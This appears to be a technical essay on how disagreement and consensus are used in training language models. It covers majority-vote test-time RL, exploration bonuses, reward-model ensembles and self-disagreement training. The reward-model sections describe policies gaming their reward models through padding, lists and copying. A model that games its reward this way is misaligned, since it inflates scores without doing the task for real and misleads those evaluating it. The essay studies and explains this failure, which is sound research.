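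The usual training algorithm, GRPO, makes such errors hard to undo. *SelectTTRL* (2026) explains that GRPO subtracts the average reward for a question from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 80% of responses match the majority, each of them gets a score of +0.5, and every other response gets −2. When the majority is wrong, the rare correct responses therefore get the largest penalty. Once all the responses match, every score is zero and the question no longer changes the model.

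*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and then takes a larger share of the vote in each round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "extinction window" for the stage at which the correct answer loses its majority. The paper tracks the share of responses that give the leading answer and how often that answer has changed in recent steps. These measures need no labels and can show that a question is still unsettled. But they may not distinguish a question the model has solved from one on which it has settled on an error, because in both cases all the responses can match and the leading answer can have stopped changing.

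Such confident shared errors are common on hard questions. When GPT-4.1's samples largely agreed in Ding's test, the shared answer was wrong about half the time, and rewarding the majority answer would have reinforced each of these errors. Voting across different models would only partly help, since they often make the same mistakes.

The method should therefore suit models that are already right on most of the questions. This fits the results of *Learning on the Job* (2025), which compared majority rewards with training on tasks selected for their relevance to the test. Majority rewards did better only for the strongest model. For the weaker Qwen3-8B, the selected tasks worked better on most benchmarks, but adding majority rewards afterwards gave the best results on every mathematics benchmark. Training on the selected tasks first may have helped by making more of the majority answers correct.

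Some proposed remedies change how votes determine the reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards most of the information in the responses. A vote of 13 to 12 produces the same label as a vote of 25 to 0. Using the full distribution can moderate the reward when the vote is close, but it can't correct an error on which nearly all the responses agree. *SelectTTRL* (October 2026) keeps the majority reward and instead selects which questions the model trains on.

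*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds an external tool that checks answers before they count as the consensus. This restores something like the second view in co-training, because running a program to do a calculation doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. If the model writes the program, the check is only partly independent, since misreading the question would make the answer and the program wrong in the same way.

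## Disagreement as a bonus or a penalty in reinforcement learning

Two classifiers trained to agree can satisfy the objective by making the same mistakes. In reinforcement learning, an ensemble can instead supply a disagreement score that a separate model, the policy, learns to raise or lower through the actions it takes or the text it writes. The ensemble's members never train on this score. They either keep learning to predict correctly or stay fixed, so the score doesn't push their outputs apart or together.

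The policy can still exploit the score, because it controls which inputs the members receive. A bonus for disagreement steers the policy towards inputs on which the members differ, and a penalty steers it away. Both use disagreement as a sign that the members have learned too little about an input, so they miss inputs on which all the members make the same error.

### A bonus for unfamiliar situations

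An agent that earns reward only at a distant goal may never reach it by chance, so researchers often add a bonus for exploring. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, compute this bonus from five predictors. Each one takes the agent's current observation $x_t$ and action $a_t$ and predicts the next observation. With $k$ predictors $f_1,\dots,f_k$ and mean prediction $\bar f$, the bonus is

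$$r_t=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\big\|f_i(x_t,a_t)-\bar f(x_t,a_t)\big\|^2.$$

This is the formula for diversity under squared error, with the next observation as the target. The predictors start from different random parameters and train on different resamplings of the agent's experience, so their predictions tend to differ where experience is scarce. Pathak and colleagues took the idea from query by committee, but their agent has to act to get data instead of asking for a label.

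When the agent visits a state on which the predictors differ, they train on what happened there, their predictions converge, and the bonus falls. The policy then has to reach other states to keep receiving a large bonus. Nothing similar limits an ensemble that trains directly on a large diversity reward, because its members' predictions can keep diverging on the same inputs.

### Why noise stops paying

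An earlier approach, often called curiosity, rewards the agent for prediction error. This works until the agent finds something random. Suppose it can toss a coin or push a door that always opens. Write heads and an open door as 1, and tails and a closed door as 0. With two predictors, the bonuses are:

| Event | Predictions | Average squared error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, early in training | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
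| Coin toss, after many tosses | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Door, early in training | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Door, after many pushes | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error can toss the coin forever and receive 0.25 each time, whereas an agent rewarded for disagreement eventually receives no reward from either event. The models' average loss is the ensemble's loss plus their diversity. The coin's randomness is part of the ensemble's loss, which the disagreement bonus doesn't include.

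The predictors need enough data for this to work. If each one learned the average of its own resampling of $n$ tosses, the variance between their predictions would be about $0.25/n$, or 0.0025 after 100 tosses. Predictors take longer to learn the average of a television's random pictures than that of a coin's tosses, and the agent can receive a bonus for observing noise until they have converged.

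Pathak and colleagues first tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both, but the prediction-error bonus stayed higher for the 1s. When they then trained agents to find a goal in a maze, the two bonuses worked about equally well in an ordinary maze, but the disagreement bonus worked better when the maze contained a television with a remote control that brought up random images. The disagreement bonus also worked better on Atari games in which the console randomly repeated the agent's previous action.

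The disagreement bonus also has a practical advantage over prediction error. It doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can use its gradient through the predictors to work out how to change the action. Prediction error depends on the real outcome, so the agent has to learn by trial and error from the size of each reward.

Pathak and colleagues used this direct method on a robot arm with three objects on a table. After 700 training interactions, 67% of the arm's actions touched unfamiliar objects, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a curiosity agent. But the curiosity agent learned by trial and error, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the training method. In simulation, a robot learned to touch an object about ten times faster with the direct method than with trial and error, which suggests that the training method explains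 much of the difference on the real robot.

*Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* (2019) repeated the comparison in three simulated environments and also found the direct method better than the plain bonus, though its own method needed even less experience. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that plans its exploration with a learned model of its surroundings. The agent uses disagreement to approximate expected information gain, or how much it can expect to learn from an action.

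A disagreement bonus doesn't help if the predictors share a mistake. If they all predict that a locked door will open, the bonus for pushing it is zero, although the agent would learn something by trying. A prediction-error bonus would reward the attempt, because the prediction would turn out to be wrong.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to write text that a reward model scores highly. During training, this text can become unlike anything the reward model learned from. Past some point the score keeps rising while the text gets worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

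Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, score each answer with several reward models and combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in one of three ways:

$$\text{mean}=\bar R,\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_i R_i,\qquad \text{mean minus variance}=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

Suppose three reward models score one answer (4, 4, 4) and another (9, 8, 1).

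| Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | Mean minus variance, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | −0.33 | 4.73 |

The disputed answer ranks higher by mean score but lower by worst-case score. By penalised score, it ranks higher only when λ is below about 0.16. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The worst-case method has no such setting, but a good answer can be rejected because a single reward model scores it too low.

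To avoid the expense of human judges, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to measure real quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and five much smaller reward models, differing only in their random seeds, learned from those labels. In many of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

In the simplest test, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and the ensemble picks the one it scores highest, with no training of the policy. By the gold model's score, ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives a maximum of 70%). These figures cover all three ways of combining scores, so part of the gain came from averaging alone. With noisy labels, though, the mean still led to overoptimisation,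 while the worst case and the variance penalty did not.

When the language model trained on the scores, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. The variance penalty also limited disagreement. With noisy labels, the variance between reward models rose about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% with the penalty.

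### Errors that every reward model shares

*Helping or Herding?*, whose tests used human judgements and more varied ensembles, reports less encouraging results. It trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, making 25 for each task and size. An ensemble could contain five reward models built on the same original model or five built on different ones.

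All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but they diverged on new text. When picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different base models disagreed more than half the time. This is another example of underspecification, because the human judgements didn't determine which answer was best.

The extra variety helped. On a task of summarising forum posts, answers chosen by the average single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with one original model and 90% for an ensemble with five. Penalising disagreement added little. Using the plain mean usually worked about as well as any other method or better, and using the worst case was generally inferior.

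Policies trained on these ensembles still raised the score in ways that didn't improve the text. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list. After training, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

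Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so the ensemble did too. If all three reward models in the earlier example gave a padded answer a score of 8, its mean, worst-case and penalised scores would all be 8, and it would win under each of these methods. *Helping or Herding?* suggests that the policy's text moves so far from the training examples that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

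The two papers may reach different conclusions partly because they measure quality differently. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the gold model defines quality, so a habit that it also rewards can't count as an error. *Helping or Herding?* provides some evidence that the choice of measure matters. It evaluated the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human data and with a language model that had never seen those data, and the language model's evaluations showed more overoptimisation.

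### Reward models trained to differ

If ordinary reward models share too many errors, an obvious reply is to train them to differ. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, do this with five low-rank adapters on one language model. Each adapter contains a matrix that determines which directions in the model's internal features it responds to. They stack the five matrices into one matrix $A$ and add a reward for

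$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F},$$

where the top is the sum of $A$'s singular values and the bottom is the square root of the sum of their squares. For two adapters with one direction each, of equal length, the ratio is 1 if the directions are the same and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

Perpendicular directions don't guarantee different scores. One adapter could respond to an answer's length in words and another to its length in characters, and both would favour padding. A penalty on gradients failed in much the same way when one network used colour in the left half and the other used colour in the right half. The adapters also train jointly on the mean of their scores, so learner collusion is possible, and some of the spread in their scores may not reflect uncertainty about the answer.

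The diversity reward changed accuracy very little. The table shows how often the reward models picked the answer that the labels favoured.

| Training | OPT, 330 million parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One fully trained reward model | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Five adapters | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Five adapters with the diversity reward | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The diversity reward had a clearer benefit for the spread of the scores. As the policy moved away from its starting point, disagreement among ordinary adapters rose quickly and then stopped distinguishing good text from overoptimised text. With the diversity reward, disagreement rose more steadily.

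That spread helped only when training penalised the policy for it. Training on the mean score of the diverse adapters still led to significant overoptimisation. When Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the mean, the overoptimisation disappeared in their summarisation test. Their main comparison is between the complete method and ordinary training with one reward model, so it doesn't show how much the diversity reward contributes beyond the penalty. They also warn that the penalty can discourage good but unusual answers.

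Other tests give conflicting results on how different the ensemble members need to be. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three small output heads did about as well as three separate reward models, even though the heads shared all their internal features. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which adapters protected against overoptimisation better than output heads did. It also describes a newer approach in which different parts of one reward model have different specialities, which usually requires more computation for each answer.

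### Questions that split one model's answers

Language models can also supply the disagreement score for training a question-writer. R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) has a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver's sampled answers to a question are split. An easy question produces the same answer every time, so the reward pushes the challenger to write questions near the limit of what the solver can do. As the solver improves, the questions have to become harder to keep splitting its answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes the result as a self-improving curriculum, and *LongZero* (2026) places R-Zero among several methods that let models learn without any human-written questions.

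This resembles the exploration bonus, but the score measures something else. R-Zero samples several answers from one solver, whereas the exploration bonus compares several predictors. The two measures can give opposite results:

| Question | Probability of "yes" from two models | Chance that two samples from the first model differ | Distance between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
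| A factual question on which the models learned different answers | 0.99 and 0.01 | 2% | 0.98 |

Samples from one model vary whenever it gives several answers substantial probability. This can mean that the model has more to learn, but it also happens when the question has no definite answer. Two models can each answer consistently and still contradict each other, and sampling only one of them would hardly reveal this.

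A question-writer rewarded for split answers can therefore earn reward for questions with random answers, a problem the exploration bonus was designed to avoid. Even a perfect solver would split its answers evenly on "Will this coin land heads?", and more training wouldn't change that. Ambiguous questions could earn the same reward, so the method needs a way to filter them out. If the solver then learns from its own majority answer, it can also reinforce its mistakes, as with other majority-vote rewards.

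*Dr. Zero* applies the two-role design to models that search for information. The solver's results guide the question-writer towards questions that are hard but checkable. The paper reports that earlier methods of this kind often do poorly on open-ended factual questions because they lack varied data and tools.

### Training a model to settle a dispute with itself

A model can also disagree with itself because a prompt tells it to. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, use such disputes to train a model to judge challenges to its answers. In their method, called Self-Disagreement, one model takes three turns:

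1. It answers a question.
2. In a separate context, it argues against that answer, even if the answer looks correct. It can't see the reference answer.
3. It returns to its first role, rules on whether the challenger's answer is correct, and gives a final answer.

Disagreement earns neither a bonus nor a penalty here. A program compares the answers with the reference answer, and training rewards only the first and third turns. The argument in the second turn earns nothing, so the model can't increase its reward by learning to write weak objections. For a correctly formatted exchange, the reward is

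$$R=b\,c_{\text{final}}+0.4\,c_{\text{ruling}}+c_{\text{first}}-0.5\,(\text{gave in}+\text{refused}).$$

Each $c$ is 1 if that part is correct and 0 otherwise. "Gave in" is 1 if the model abandons a right answer and ends up wrong, and "refused" is 1 if it stays wrong after a correct challenge. The multiplier $b$ is 2 if the first answer and the challenger's answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise. This gives the following rewards:

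| First answer | Challenger's answer | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | rejects the challenge and keeps its answer | 2.4 |
| right | wrong | accepts the challenge and ends up wrong | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | accepts the challenge and ends up right | 1.4 |
| wrong | right | rejects the challenge and stays wrong | −0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | rejects the challenge and finds the right answer | 2.4 |

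The penalties apply in both directions because a penalty only for giving in would encourage the model to ignore every challenge.

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on questions of intermediate difficulty for them (476 for Qwen). They then tested the models on 327 other questions against 17 challengers, most of them outside models. The table shows how often each model ended up with the right answer when only one side of the dispute was right.

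| Who was right | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| The challenger | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |
| Average of the two rows | 68.7% | 71.1% | 59.2% | 72.5% |

Before training, both models accepted most correct challenges, but Gemma also accepted most of the wrong ones and Qwen nearly half. After training, both kept far more of their right answers but also rejected many more correct challenges. Over all the questions, accuracy after a challenge rose by 12.3 points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma. If the two situations in the table were equally common, the gain would be only 2.4 points for Qwen, though still 13.3 for Gemma. Much of Qwen's improvement therefore came from switching less often, which raises accuracy when the model is right more often than its challenger.

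Training also appears to improve the models' judgement about when to switch answers. Abbasloo and Cheng measure this with an odds ratio, which is 1 for a model that ignores every challenge, and so keeps its answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, and higher for one that keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Training raised the ratio from 6.0 to 9.1 for Qwen and from 4.6 to 10.6 for Gemma. Abbasloo and Cheng also biased the untrained Gemma towards its first answers until it switched as rarely as the trained one. When both were given the same first answers and the same challenges from two outside models, the biased Gemma was still 7.5 and 4.4 points less accurate than the trained one.

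Learning to answer questions better didn't have this effect. The next table gives average accuracy on nine public benchmarks after a challenge. In the first two columns of results, each model faces its own challenge. In the last column, every version of Qwen has the same first answers and faces the same challenges from Gemini-3.8-flash.

| Method | Qwen, own challenge | Gemma, own challenge | Qwen, Gemini's challenge |
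|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.0% | 19.9% | 52.3% |
| Training for a correct first answer | 50.1% | 23.1% | 51.4% |
| SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself | 53.2% | 31.5% | 51.6% |
| Majority of 64 answers, no training | 52.2% | 23.1% | 50.2% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.9% | 37.8% | 66.4% |

The last column is the most useful test because it rules out two other explanations: better first answers and weaker objections from the trained model. Against Claude-Haiku-4.5, Qwen improved less, from 49.4% to 55.5%.

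### What the dispute contributes

Abbasloo and Cheng removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. In this test on the 327 questions, the challenges to Qwen's answers came from Qwen itself. "Gave in" is the share of all scored questions on which Qwen abandoned a right answer and ended up wrong.

| Training | Gave in | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 62.8% |
| Correct first answer only | 13.9% | 61.7% |
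| Second look at its own answer, with no challenge | 15.0% | 60.7% |
| Full dispute, but only the first answer earns reward | 14.0% | 61.8% |
| Full dispute, but the ruling earns no reward | 2.9% | 70.5% |
| Complete method | 1.0% | 73.5% |

Most of the gain came from rewarding the answer given after the challenge. Rewarding the ruling added a smaller amount, and having the dispute during training produced no gain by itself.

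The content of the challenge mattered too. When Abbasloo and Cheng replaced it with a fixed paragraph of vague criticism that proposed no answer, Qwen's gain on the nine benchmarks fell from 5.9 points to 2.7. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, was no better as a challenger, with a gain of 5.1 points. The two roles don't need to make independent errors here because the reference answer determines which answer is correct, a check that majority-vote rewards lack.

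The instruction to object also makes the challenger's objection a poor sign that an answer is wrong, because the challenger argues against right answers as well as wrong ones. The model therefore has to judge the argument on its merits.

The same recipe raised accuracy after a challenge in four more models, by 2.3 to 15.1 points. The smallest gain was for Qwen3-14B, which rarely gave in even before training. All the trained models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the main experiments allowed only one round of challenge. The method also needs questions whose answers a program can check, and Abbasloo and Cheng leave open whether it could work without them.
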